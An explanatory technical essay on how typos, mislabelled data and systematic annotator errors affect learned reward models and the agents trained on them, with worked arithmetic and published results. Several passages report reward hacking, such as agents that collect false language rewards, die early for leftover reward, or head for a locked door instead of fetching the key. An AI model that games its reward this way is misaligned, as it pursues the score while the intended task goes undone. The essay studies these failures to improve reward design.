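Errors in the training text are a different problem from errors in the text a model later scores. LEARN had both, so its training included some of the kind of text it would later score. The real robot in LOReL was trained on crowdsourced text but received clean commands from the researchers. A model trained on mostly clean text has had less chance to adapt to typos.

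Typos at the time of use also affect modern language reward models, which score a chatbot's response to a prompt. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models in *reWordBench*, using pairs of responses where one is known to be better. They altered the prompt and both responses in ways that should not change the ranking, and counted how often each model still scored the better response higher. Three of the alterations imitate typing errors by changing one character in 30% of the words.

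| Character edit | Median change in accuracy | Largest loss | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced by its keyboard neighbour | −5 points | −17 points | 8 of 10 |
| Letter inserted | −4 points | −18 points | 9 of 10 |
| Letter deleted | −3.5 points | −11 points | 8 of 10 |

These losses are modest for most models, given that typos are far more frequent here than in the published LEARN sample. Ordinary language models are similarly sensitive to typos. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that hitting neighbouring keys by mistake lowered accuracy by roughly 1 to 5 points on reasoning, coding and knowledge tests.

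Typos affect the models very differently, though, and size doesn't explain the differences. A 70-billion-parameter model lost 2 points to keyboard typos, while a 27-billion-parameter model lost 17. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 75% to 81%. That improvement isn't a sign of robustness, since a few typos shouldn't change which response is better.

A person's ability to read a text is also a poor guide to whether a model can. Wu and colleagues replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one. The text looks the same to a human, but the computer treats the lookalikes as different characters, so familiar words no longer match the encoder's list. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 90% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Keyboard typos lowered the same model's accuracy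 by 4 points, and paraphrases in correct English lowered it by 16.

Accuracy may understate the effect on training, since Wu and colleagues found that scores could shift considerably even when the ranking stayed the same.

### Misspelled and reworded robot commands

Several groups ran similar tests on robots in 2026. Most used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a typed command and output the robot's movements. These models are policies, not reward models, so the text goes directly into the model that controls the robot. The tests are still useful evidence about how encoders handle rough text.

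In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven such policies commands with typos in 3%, 10% or 24% of the characters. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household jobs such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". In that 41-character command, the three levels mean about one, four and ten typos. "Climbling down the ladder" has one extra letter in 25 characters, or 4%, which is near the mildest level.

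With nothing altered, the policies succeeded in 79–97% of runs. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 97% to 74.5% under light image compression, which a person would barely notice, so something else about the altered runs may be lowering every score. The table therefore uses light compression, rather than the unaltered runs, as the reference point. It gives success rates for five of the policies, with 200 runs per figure.

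| Policy | Light image compression | Typos in 3% of characters | 10% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% | 58.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 64.5% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 24.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 61.5% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| UniVLA | 50.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 32.5% |

At the mildest level, every policy did about as well as with light compression. The differences are under four points and could easily be chance, so an occasional typo of the kind crowdworkers make seems nearly harmless here. At 24%, where almost every word has an error, all five policies did clearly worse, and TBD-VLA lost more than half of its successes.

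Correctly spelled additions could do much more harm. When Chen and colleagues added one distracting clause to the otherwise unchanged command, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped to 0.5%, though most of the other policies handled the addition.

Some of this tolerance may arise because the policy hardly uses the command, so typos in it have little effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave robot policies an instruction for a different task from the expected one. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one policy carried out the new instruction in 98% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects had always identified the task, the same policy relied on the layout and carried out the new instruction in 0% of trials.

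*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a similar pattern in LIBERO. Replacing the noun in a command had only a limited effect on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in three of the four task groups. The effect was larger in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and the policy has to rely on the words. A tolerance test is therefore only convincing if the policy also fails when the command is wrong. Likewise, a reward model that scores "climb dwon the ladder" correctly should give "climb up the ladder" a different score.

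When policies do depend on the wording, small changes can have large effects. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but succeeded only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". With an older policy, π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. They searched for large effects and kept the ones they found, so a typical edit has a much smaller effect. But the Pepsi result shows that a change in form can determine whether a robot succeeds even when the meaning stays the same.

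Tests with less selective rewording also show large drops in success. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that policies with 97–99% success on LIBERO-Goal dropped to 46–76% when the commands were paraphrased. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrases ranged from 51% to 82% depending on the model, and the models that handled altered images best didn't always handle altered wording best.

Errors caused by a change in wording may arise after the encoder. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traced paraphrased commands through three policies and found that the language part of the model preserved the information about the correct task, but the part that produces movements mishandled it. A reward model could fail in the same way if its encoder places "climbling" close to "climbing" but its later layers were never trained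 to handle the small remaining difference.

### Practice with varied text

Training on more varied wording reduces these failures. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) expanded 40 training commands into 800 paraphrases to train a small robot policy. Without the paraphrases, success on reworded commands was 12.3 points lower, while success under the six other kinds of disturbance stayed the same. In *RobustVLA* (2025), rewording the commands cut π0's success rate from 96.0% to 78.7%. A version trained to withstand several kinds of disturbance reached 91.3% on the reworded commands and lost only half a point on the normal ones.

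The benefit can extend to errors that the training didn't include. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On chat questions, altered text of all kinds, including typos, then lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for a model trained in the usual way. The paraphrase training also lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 3.1 points. Training on paraphrases doesn't remove the problem entirely. The π0 model that Watts and Cui tested had already trained on rephrased commands and still showed swings of up to 61 points.

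Crowdsourced descriptions already contain some of this variety. Three people who describe the same clip will choose different verbs, drop different articles and occasionally misspell different words. If a developer corrects all of the training descriptions but not the commands that users type, the model will train on text without typos and then have to score text that contains them. It would be safer to run the same spell-checker on both the descriptions and the commands, or on neither.

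## Why do random mistakes partly cancel out, and systematic ones not?

Even a perfect text encoder can't correct a description that belongs to another clip. If such errors are random, they are spread thinly across all kinds of behaviour, while correct descriptions consistently point to the right one. The reward model can still find the right behaviour, but with less confidence. Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way because they repeatedly point to the same wrong behaviour.

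### Descriptions attached to the wrong clips

Suppose workers describe 1,000 clips. In 100 of the clips the player mostly presses "down", and 100 of the descriptions say "climb down". If the descriptions were unrelated to the clips, about 10 clips would have both (a tenth of a tenth of 1,000). Suppose 40 do. Let r be the actual count divided by the count expected by chance, which here is 40/10 = 4. When a behaviour and a phrase occur together less often than they would by chance, r is below 1.

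A reward model like LEARN learns this ratio without anyone calculating it. Its training data consists of matched pairs and mismatched pairs, in which a clip gets a description drawn at random. If there are equally many of each, then for every 10 mismatched pairs that combine "mostly down" with "climb down", there are 40 matched ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is a match is therefore 40/50, or r/(r + 1). LEARN's score is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, which works out as

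φ = (r − 1)/(r + 1)

For r = 4 the score is 0.60, and for r = 0.25 it is −0.60.

If 30% of the descriptions are shuffled among the clips, 28 of the 40 true coincidences remain, and the shuffled descriptions add about 3 by chance. The total is then 31, so r falls from 4 to 3.1. In general, if a share e of the descriptions is attached at random, the model learns (1 − e)r + e instead of r.

| Share attached at random | Score of a good match (r = 4) | Score of a poor match (r = 0.25) | Gap |
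|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.57 | −0.51 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.36 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.43 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.17 |

For a fixed command, the ranking of behaviours never changes, because the formula moves every r towards 1 by the same proportion. The contrast between behaviours does shrink, but unevenly. At 30%, the good match loses 0.09 while the poor match gains 0.24, so the model overrates wrong behaviour sooner than it underrates right behaviour.

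A phrase that workers use equally often for every kind of clip gets a score near zero. "Good game" is as common for ladders as for jumps, so its r is about 1 for every behaviour. It also has little effect on the scores of other phrases. If lazy workers type "Good game" for a random fifth of the clips, "climb down" becomes a fifth rarer both overall and for downward clips, so its r is still 4. The only loss is a fifth of the data. Goyal and colleagues discarded a worker's whole set over one "Good game!", which makes sense mainly because that worker's other five descriptions may be careless in ways that are harder to spot.

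The "do nothing" labels harmed the LOReL robot far more than we would expect from this arithmetic. Workers often used the phrase when a clip confused them, so the labels probably weren't spread evenly across clips.

The derivation assumes that the network is flexible enough and has enough data to learn the true ratios, and that all the mismatched pairs reuse real clips. But some of LEARN's mismatched pairs combine a description with randomly generated action counts, which human players would rarely produce. Shuffled descriptions then add more to behaviours that are common in human play than to others, so two behaviours with nearly equal scores could swap ranks.

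### Labels with two options

Preference labels allow a similar calculation. Suppose 90% of careful judges would pick response A over response B, and then a random 20% of all labels get flipped by accident. The share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A is still the majority choice, but its lead over an even split has dropped from 0.40 to 0.24. In general, if q is the share for A without errors and p is the rate of random flips,

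noisy share − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

If each label is flipped at random with probability p below one half, the share of positive labels for any given input stays on the same side of ½, so the best classifier doesn't change. The signal is weaker because the share's distance from ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2p.

A weaker signal takes more labels to detect. The random fluctuation in a share based on n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so detecting a signal 0.6 times as large just as clearly takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)².

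| Labels flipped at random | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | No amount is enough |

A worker who picks at random is right half the time. If 10% of labels come from such workers, only 5% are wrong, and the requester needs about 1.2 times the data. If the same 10% come from workers who deliberately pick the worse response, as the contractor Cox interviewed sometimes did, the requester needs 1.6 times the data. In both cases the honest workers outvote the others, provided the deliberate errors are spread evenly over the items.

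Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from inspections that are sometimes wrong. They proved that the official can succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest inspection results, if errors are independent and affect fewer than half the cases. With an error rate p of 20%, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the results, and a rule that is wrong about a tenth of travellers disagrees with 26%. The errors reduce the difference between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 6, again a factor of 1 − 2p.

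Errors are often more common in one direction. For example, workers might reject 40% of the good matches but never approve a bad one. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that unequal flip rates move the classifier's cut-off. In this example, the classifier would approve a behaviour only if it were at least 83% likely to be good, when the correct cut-off is 50%. They also showed how to correct for this by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights in training. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

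A shifted cut-off matters less for a reward model, because the agent trains on the scores themselves. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which is about sorting gamma rays from other particles, points out that noisy labels are enough to learn a good scoring function and that only the cut-off is difficult. This holds if the two flip rates add up to less than 1 and depend only on the true label.

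Random flips do shrink the differences between scores. A standard preference-trained reward model converts the difference between two responses' scores into a probability that people prefer the first. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how random flips distort these differences in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. By their formula, with 20% of labels flipped, a true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.57, a difference of 3 to 1.22 and a difference of 6 to 1.38. No difference can exceed 1.39, however large the true one is. The better response still scores higher, but it becomes hard to tell how much better it is. A developer who knows the noise rate can reverse the formula to undo the distortion.

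Preference training on language models seems to follow the same rule. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that a model's error can stay near zero as random flips increase, if good and bad examples are well separated. Rearranging their condition on the noise rate p shows that the number of examples must grow as 1/(1 − 2p)², apart from a logarithmic factor. The model needs a lot more data when good and bad examples overlap more.

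Developers usually have a fixed amount of data, so in practice noisy labels lower accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84% on RewardBench, a standard test. It scored 76% when half of its training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, and 53%, close to guessing, when all of them were. For two-way labels, replacing half would flip 25% of them and require four times as much data to compensate, so a drop of eight points is fairly mild.

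Random mistakes can do more harm when the model is too simple to represent the best classifier. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes an earlier result in which common training methods, applied to models of limited flexibility, did no better than guessing even though the labels were flipped completely at random.

### When the errors share a direction

Everything so far depends on the errors being unrelated to the behaviour. Consider two datasets in which workers judge whether clips fit "go left". In the first, they make random mistakes on 10.5% of clips. In the second, they misjudge 5% of the clips where the character walks and 60% of those where it leaps, because many of them think a leap doesn't count. If a tenth of the clips show leaps and the rest show walking, the second dataset's noise rate is also 10.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%).

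With enough clips, a model trained on the first dataset gets everything right, but one trained on the second gets every leap wrong because the majority label for a leap is wrong in that dataset. Extra data only makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

Angluin and Laird gave an extreme example in which a wrong rule fits the labels better than the correct one, even though the average noise rate is below one half. There are two kinds of item, and both belong in the category. One makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that leaves out the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%.

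For mistakes to cancel out, the correct answer must therefore still be the most common one for each kind of item. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general theory. It defines a relative signal strength for each item, which measures how clearly the noisy labels favour the correct answer compared with clean labels. When each of two possible labels is flipped to the other with probability p, the signal strength is 1 − 2p. More data reduces the error as long as the signal is positive. Where the noise has changed the most common answer, the signal is zero, and no method that uses only the noisy labels can reliably recover the correct one.

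High noise rates can be harmless by this measure. Zhu and colleagues studied small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. In the noisiest version of the dataset, 40.21% of the labels were wrong, yet the researchers estimated that the signal had vanished for at most 4% of the images. With ten categories, the wrong labels are split among nine options and rarely concentrate on one. If they were spread evenly, the correct label would stay the most common until nearly 90% of labels were wrong.

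Game descriptions also have many possible wrong answers, which helps when workers are merely careless but not when they agree on a wrong answer. Workers on a crowdsourcing platform have several reasons to agree.

Workers can make the same mistakes because they all read the same instructions. Every worker who described clips for Goyal and colleagues saw the sample answer "Jump once while going left." The short list of published descriptions includes "go left jumping once", and two of the three descriptions for the failed Task 14 begin with "jump once". This could be coincidence, since players do jump once. But if the sample had contained a mistake or an odd word, workers could have repeated it throughout the data.

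The workers' language is another reason systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If workers write "jump" for leaps in every direction, the word has the same r with all of them. The model correctly learns that "jump" doesn't indicate a direction, and a million more clips described the same way wouldn't change this.

Workers also tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, but this is only sometimes a problem. If two responses are almost equally good, people will split nearly evenly, and training on their labels leads the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes between two simulated judges. One is unbiased and noisy mainly on close comparisons. The other flips 10% or 15% of its labels regardless of how obvious the comparison is, which produces labels that no reward function can explain.

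Hard cases do damage when most people get them wrong. Suppose one response contains a confident error that takes ten minutes to check, and workers have two minutes. If 60% of them prefer it, the reward model learns to favour confident errors. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that noise in preference data generally varies from item to item. They also note that the error rates generally can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone. A 60–40 split in favour of the wrong response looks the same as a 60–40 split in favour of a slightly better one.

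Theorists have also studied the worst case, in which an opponent who knows the learning algorithm chooses the errors. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a target error rate of ε, no amount of data is enough once the share of malicious examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), a limit that *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes as well known. A target of 90% accuracy therefore requires that less than 9.1% of examples be malicious, though it could still be reached with 40% random flips, given 25 times the data. Ordinary crowdworkers are far less dangerous than such an opponent, since they don't coordinate or know which clips matter most. Still, the comparison shows that the damage depends heavily on where the errors fall, as well as on how many there are.

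### When the network memorises

Random errors cancel only if the model has to find one rule that fits many examples. A large network can instead learn each example separately, including the wrong ones, and then the errors don't average out. For example, it might learn that clip 412 goes with "go left" because the two are paired in the data, even though the character in the clip climbs down a ladder.

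Wang and colleagues point out that the usual way of training reward models gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly according to their labels. Suppose a model has correctly learned that response A beats response B by 3 points. The pair has a weight of about 0.05 if its label agrees, and about 0.95, or 20 times as much, if its label is wrong. Correctly labelled pairs can still have more total weight when they are the majority. But late in training, when the model already fits most of them, the mislabelled pairs make up a large part of what is left to learn.

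Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of training on noisy image labels. A full network (ResNet-50) became less accurate as the noise increased. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on fixed features from a pretrained network barely changed, because the classifier didn't have the capacity to memorise individual images. With a strong feature extractor, the linear classifier still scored 95.7% when 40.21% of the labels were wrong.

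Among LEARN's text encoders, the fixed InferSent likewise has less room to memorise than RNNOnly, which learns every word from scratch. A typo could even make memorising easier. If "climbling" appears in only one description, it identifies that clip, and RNNOnly could learn an arbitrary association with it.

Goyal and colleagues guarded against this. They trained LEARN for 50 passes through 160,000 pairs, but kept the version that was most accurate on 40,000 validation pairs from other rooms, where memorising the training clips would not help. The validation descriptions were uncorrected too, but the check still works despite random errors, for the same reason that the customs official can learn from faulty inspections. It would not have caught a systematic error, because the validation descriptions would have contained the same error.

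### Asking several people

Requesters often collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. If each worker errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), and the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time.

| Chance that one worker is wrong | Chance that a majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
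| 40% | 35.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

The last row shows the systematic case, where most workers get an item wrong and voting makes the label worse. If the workers all share one misunderstanding, three labels are hardly better than one.

Even for random errors, voting is often a poor use of money. By the data-cost formula, a label with a 20% chance of error is worth (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, of a clean one. Three such labels on three different clips are therefore worth 1.08 clean labels. If all three are for the same clip, a majority vote turns them into one label with a 10.4% error rate, worth 0.63 of a clean one. If clips are plentiful and the model isn't memorising, the requester gains more by labelling new clips than by voting.

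Results on the photograph data used by Zhu and colleagues support this. In one version of the data, each image's label is the majority vote of three people. In three other versions, it is one person's label. Their simple classifier scored 98.69% with the majority-vote labels and between 98.65% and 98.80% with the single labels. Tripling the number of labels per image did not improve the score, presumably because the errors were already cancelling out across images.

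Comparisons can also provide repetition without anyone judging the same pair twice. If every response in a group is compared once with every other, each response collects many labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the response with the highest share of wins gets ever closer to the true best as the group grows. They also trained reward models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. Performance improved with more data along the same kind of curve as without noise, but averaging out the noise took more comparisons. Their simulated errors fell mainly on close pairs, which is less harmful than flipping a third of all labels regardless of how close the pairs are.

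Free-text descriptions are harder to vote on because correct ones can differ. LEARN's three descriptions of a clip might be "go down", "climb the ladder" and "descend slowly". Goyal and colleagues treated each one as a separate training example, so a model that trained on a careless description also trained on two better ones for the same clip. Contradictory descriptions, such as "Open the door" and "Close the door", can still reveal an error, but with only two, someone has to watch the clip to tell which is wrong.

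Workers may agree because a clip is clear or because they share a mistake. Agreement alone can't distinguish the two, but an outside check can. Pan and colleagues use a small set of clean labels, from targeted expert audits or repeated annotation, to estimate how error-prone each of the other labels is. Repeated annotation supplies clean labels only if the annotators don't share the error, so for a case like the leaps in "go left", the requester needs an expert who knows that a leap counts.

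## How do errors in the reward change what the agent learns?

Voting and expert checks catch only some label errors, so a reward model trained on crowd labels will still score some behaviour wrongly. The harm depends on how the training program turns scores into rewards. LEARN's formula cancels most wrong scores by the end of an attempt, so they can slow the agent's learning without changing which policy is best. If a program uses the raw scores as rewards, the errors don't cancel, and the agent may earn more reward from the model's mistakes than from doing the task.

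### How wrong scores cancel

Adding a bonus for promising behaviour can change which policy earns the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football agent that earns a bonus each time it touches the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly and never try to win.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation a score φ, called its potential, and at each step the agent gets the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. LEARN computes its language reward this way.

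In a three-step attempt with scores φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, the discounted language rewards add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) = γ³φ₃ − φ₀

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. After N steps, the sum is γᴺ times the final score, minus the starting score.

The starting score is the same for every attempt because the agent hasn't acted yet. If the program also fixes the final score, usually at 0, every attempt gets the same total from the language reward. The task reward alone then determines which policy is best, even if the scores in between are wrong.

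The table shows three invented attempts, with a final score of 0 and with γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Attempt | Scores | Language rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs down, scored correctly | 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.7 | 0 |
| Climbs down, scored too low | 0, −0.5, −0.2, 0 | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 | 0 |
| Walks left, scored too high | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | +0.9, 0, −0.9 | 0 |

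An agent that walks left gets 0.9 immediately and loses it only when the attempt ends. Early in training, it may well walk left in many attempts before the learning algorithm connects the later loss with the earlier gain.

### What can break the guarantee

The cancellation fails if the final state's potential differs between attempts. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

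LEARN could have the same problem. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the language reward has a weight of 1. One agent reaches the goal after 100 steps with a final score of 0.2. After discounting, it gets 0.37 from the task reward and 0.07 from the leftover language reward, for a total of 0.44. Another agent presses "down" ten times, reaches a score of 0.9 and dies. It gets 0.81 from the leftover language reward, so dying early earns more reward than finishing the task.

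Grześ's solution is to set the score to 0 whenever an attempt ends, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same situation can keep its normal score in attempts that continue. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned score won't be 0 at the end unless developers explicitly set it to 0. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same requirement for rewards that depend on the agent's history, as LEARN's do.

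In their proof for LEARN, Goyal and colleagues add the action counts to the description of the agent's situation and then apply the 1999 result. They don't mention final scores in the proof. If their program didn't set these scores to 0, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for their agents.

Setting the final score to 0 can give the agent a positive reward even for a bad ending, as *Reward Machines* (2020) describes. If LEARN's score is −0.6 when the character dies, the last step gives a reward of 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6. This only returns what the agent lost earlier, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent may learn for a while that dying is a good way to end a bad run.

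The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which an agent may not find in the time available. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) says that agents with and without shaping converge to the same policies but differ while they learn. LEARN's results roughly fit this. The misleading scores in Task 14 slowed learning but didn't make the final policies significantly worse, although ten runs per description may be too few to detect a small loss.

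Finally, potential-based shaping needs a task reward to add to. Without one, every attempt would earn the same total reward and the agent would have nothing to learn. A developer without a task reward therefore usually trains the agent on the reward model's raw score, and whatever the model wrongly rewards becomes part of the goal.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only rewards from a vision-language model, which takes in video and text. The model often gave the reward too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the average reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

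### Random noise in LEARN's scores

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much inaccuracy LEARN's agents could tolerate. They added normally distributed noise with mean 0 to φ, varying the standard deviation from 0.01 to 1. On Task 8, the only task they report for this test, agents with the language reward did better than agents without it, even at high noise levels.

That is a lot of noise for a score that runs from −1 to 1. At the highest setting, nearly a third of the random numbers are above 1 or below −1, enough to turn a neutral score into the best or worst possible score.

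But random error is also the easiest kind to tolerate. If the program saves each noisy score and subtracts it at the next step, the agent loses a random gain of 0.5 one step later. And since the noise doesn't favour any action, the agent can't learn to collect it.

A reward model that has learned a wrong association makes the same mistake in every attempt, so a more informative test would have been to raise the score for one wrong action, such as "left", by a fixed amount throughout training. Task 14 is the closest the original experiment came to such a test, and the language reward did harm there.

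### Worse than no language reward

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, Huang and colleagues tried language rewards on much longer tasks in three games:

- Montezuma's Revenge, with a list of 97 instructions for getting through the game.
- Minigrid, a grid of rooms in which the agent has to touch several objects in the right order.
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, with instructions that lead up to mining a diamond.

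The two reward models are built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. One is a version of PixL2R, which Goyal and colleagues made for a robot arm. It compares the current instruction with the latest frame of the game. The other, ELLM-, compares the instruction with recent changes on the screen. Both convert the instruction and the images into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are.

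All the agents learned with PPO, the algorithm used in the LEARN experiment. Some got no extra reward, some got a language reward, and some got a reward from a method called DEIR for reaching unfamiliar situations. The scores below measure how reliably the agents completed the instructions. They can only be compared within the same game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
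| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language (PixL2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language (ELLM-) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Averaged over the three games, agents with PixL2R scored 49% lower than agents rewarded for novelty, and agents with ELLM- scored 41% lower. Most of the gap comes from Minigrid and Crafter.

Plain PPO, which uses no extra reward, beat agents trained with either language reward in all three games here, though only narrowly in Montezuma. In contrast, LEARN's agents easily beat plain PPO. Adding the novelty reward didn't solve the problem. In Minigrid, PixL2R and novelty together scored 17.3, less than a third of the score with novelty alone.

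The reward models don't account for all of this. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions was also a handicap, because it didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. An agent that ignored the list could defend itself.

Still, the rewards were often wrong. When Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received them in Montezuma, they found rewards all over the rooms, including for falling off cliffs. They also gave the reward models deliberately mismatched pairs: clips played backwards, instructions with "do not" added, and clips that showed only one part of a two-part instruction. The models scored many of these pairs highly.

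A false reward could also disrupt the rest of the attempt. The program scored the agent against one instruction at a time and moved to the next once the agent had collected 2 points. An agent that earned those points for the wrong behaviour would start the second instruction without having carried out the first.

### Clean labels, false rewards

Crowdworkers' mistakes can't explain these results. The labels for Crafter came from the game's internal data, and those for Minigrid came from tasks that a planning program solved. The two games together supplied 80,000 training pairs. For Montezuma, the researchers labelled about 300 pairs by hand, with descriptions such as "jump over the skull". They even included altered pairs like the ones above as examples of mismatches.

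The reward models did well on held-out test clips, at least in Crafter. When PixL2R classified a clip as a match, it was right 98% of the time, yet agents trained with its reward scored little more than half as much as agents trained with plain PPO.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the clips and what agents do. The clips came from expert play, while a new agent gets into situations that no expert would. The reward model has no training examples of those situations, so its scores for them are unreliable.

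False rewards are a bigger problem when good behavior is rare. Suppose a reward model rewards every good moment and wrongly rewards 1% of bad ones. If half of the test clips are good, about 99% of its rewards are correct. But a new agent may do the right thing in only one moment out of 1,000, and then the model gives about ten false rewards for every true one, even though its accuracy on good and bad moments is unchanged.

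A developer who corrects every crowdsourced description will still get false rewards. Content errors in the descriptions would presumably add to them, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### False rewards against missing ones

A reward model can reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction (a false positive) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative).

To compare missing rewards with false ones, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with an artificial one that used the game's internal data and made only the errors they chose. One version left out a percentage of the correct rewards. Another kept all the correct rewards but added false ones, a tenth the size, to the same percentage of irrelevant situations. Agents could collect each false reward only once. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did.

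However, the same percentage can produce very different numbers of errors in the two versions. A task might have 20 correct rewards and 5,000 irrelevant situations. At 10%, the version with missing rewards would lose 2 rewards worth 2 points in total, while the version with false rewards would gain 500 worth 50 points. This imbalance is arguably realistic, since a real reward model also has far more chances to reward bad behaviour than to miss good behaviour. But it means the experiment doesn't show that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward.

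Another experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, shows more clearly what kind of false reward harms learning. Its novelty reward was random network distillation, as in the 2023 study by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn. Learning speed is again the area under the learning curve.

| Rewards | Learning speed | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | None | 0% |
| Perfect language reward | 0.287 | 100% |
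| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty + perfect language reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty + small rewards for getting near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty + rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

With a perfect language reward, plain PPO went from complete failure to complete success, so the idea behind LEARN is sound when the scores are accurate. The same reward added little for an agent that already explored well, where the improvement of 0.058 was smaller than the spread between runs.

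An agent with only the novelty reward gets none of the language rewards it should receive, a false negative rate of 100%, yet it still succeeded every time. Adding imprecise language rewards made the agent much slower and less reliable. Some agents collected rewards for being close to a target while they were falling past it.

The worst result came from rewarding agents for completing instructions in any order. The last instruction was to walk left to the door, which was locked. Agents kept heading for the door to collect that reward instead of fetching the key. They could have earned more by completing every instruction, but most never discovered this.

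When the reward model fails to reward a useful action, the agent keeps searching, as it would have without the model. But if the model rewards a wrong action, the learning algorithm makes that action more common, so the agent collects more of the false reward and has fewer chances to find anything better.

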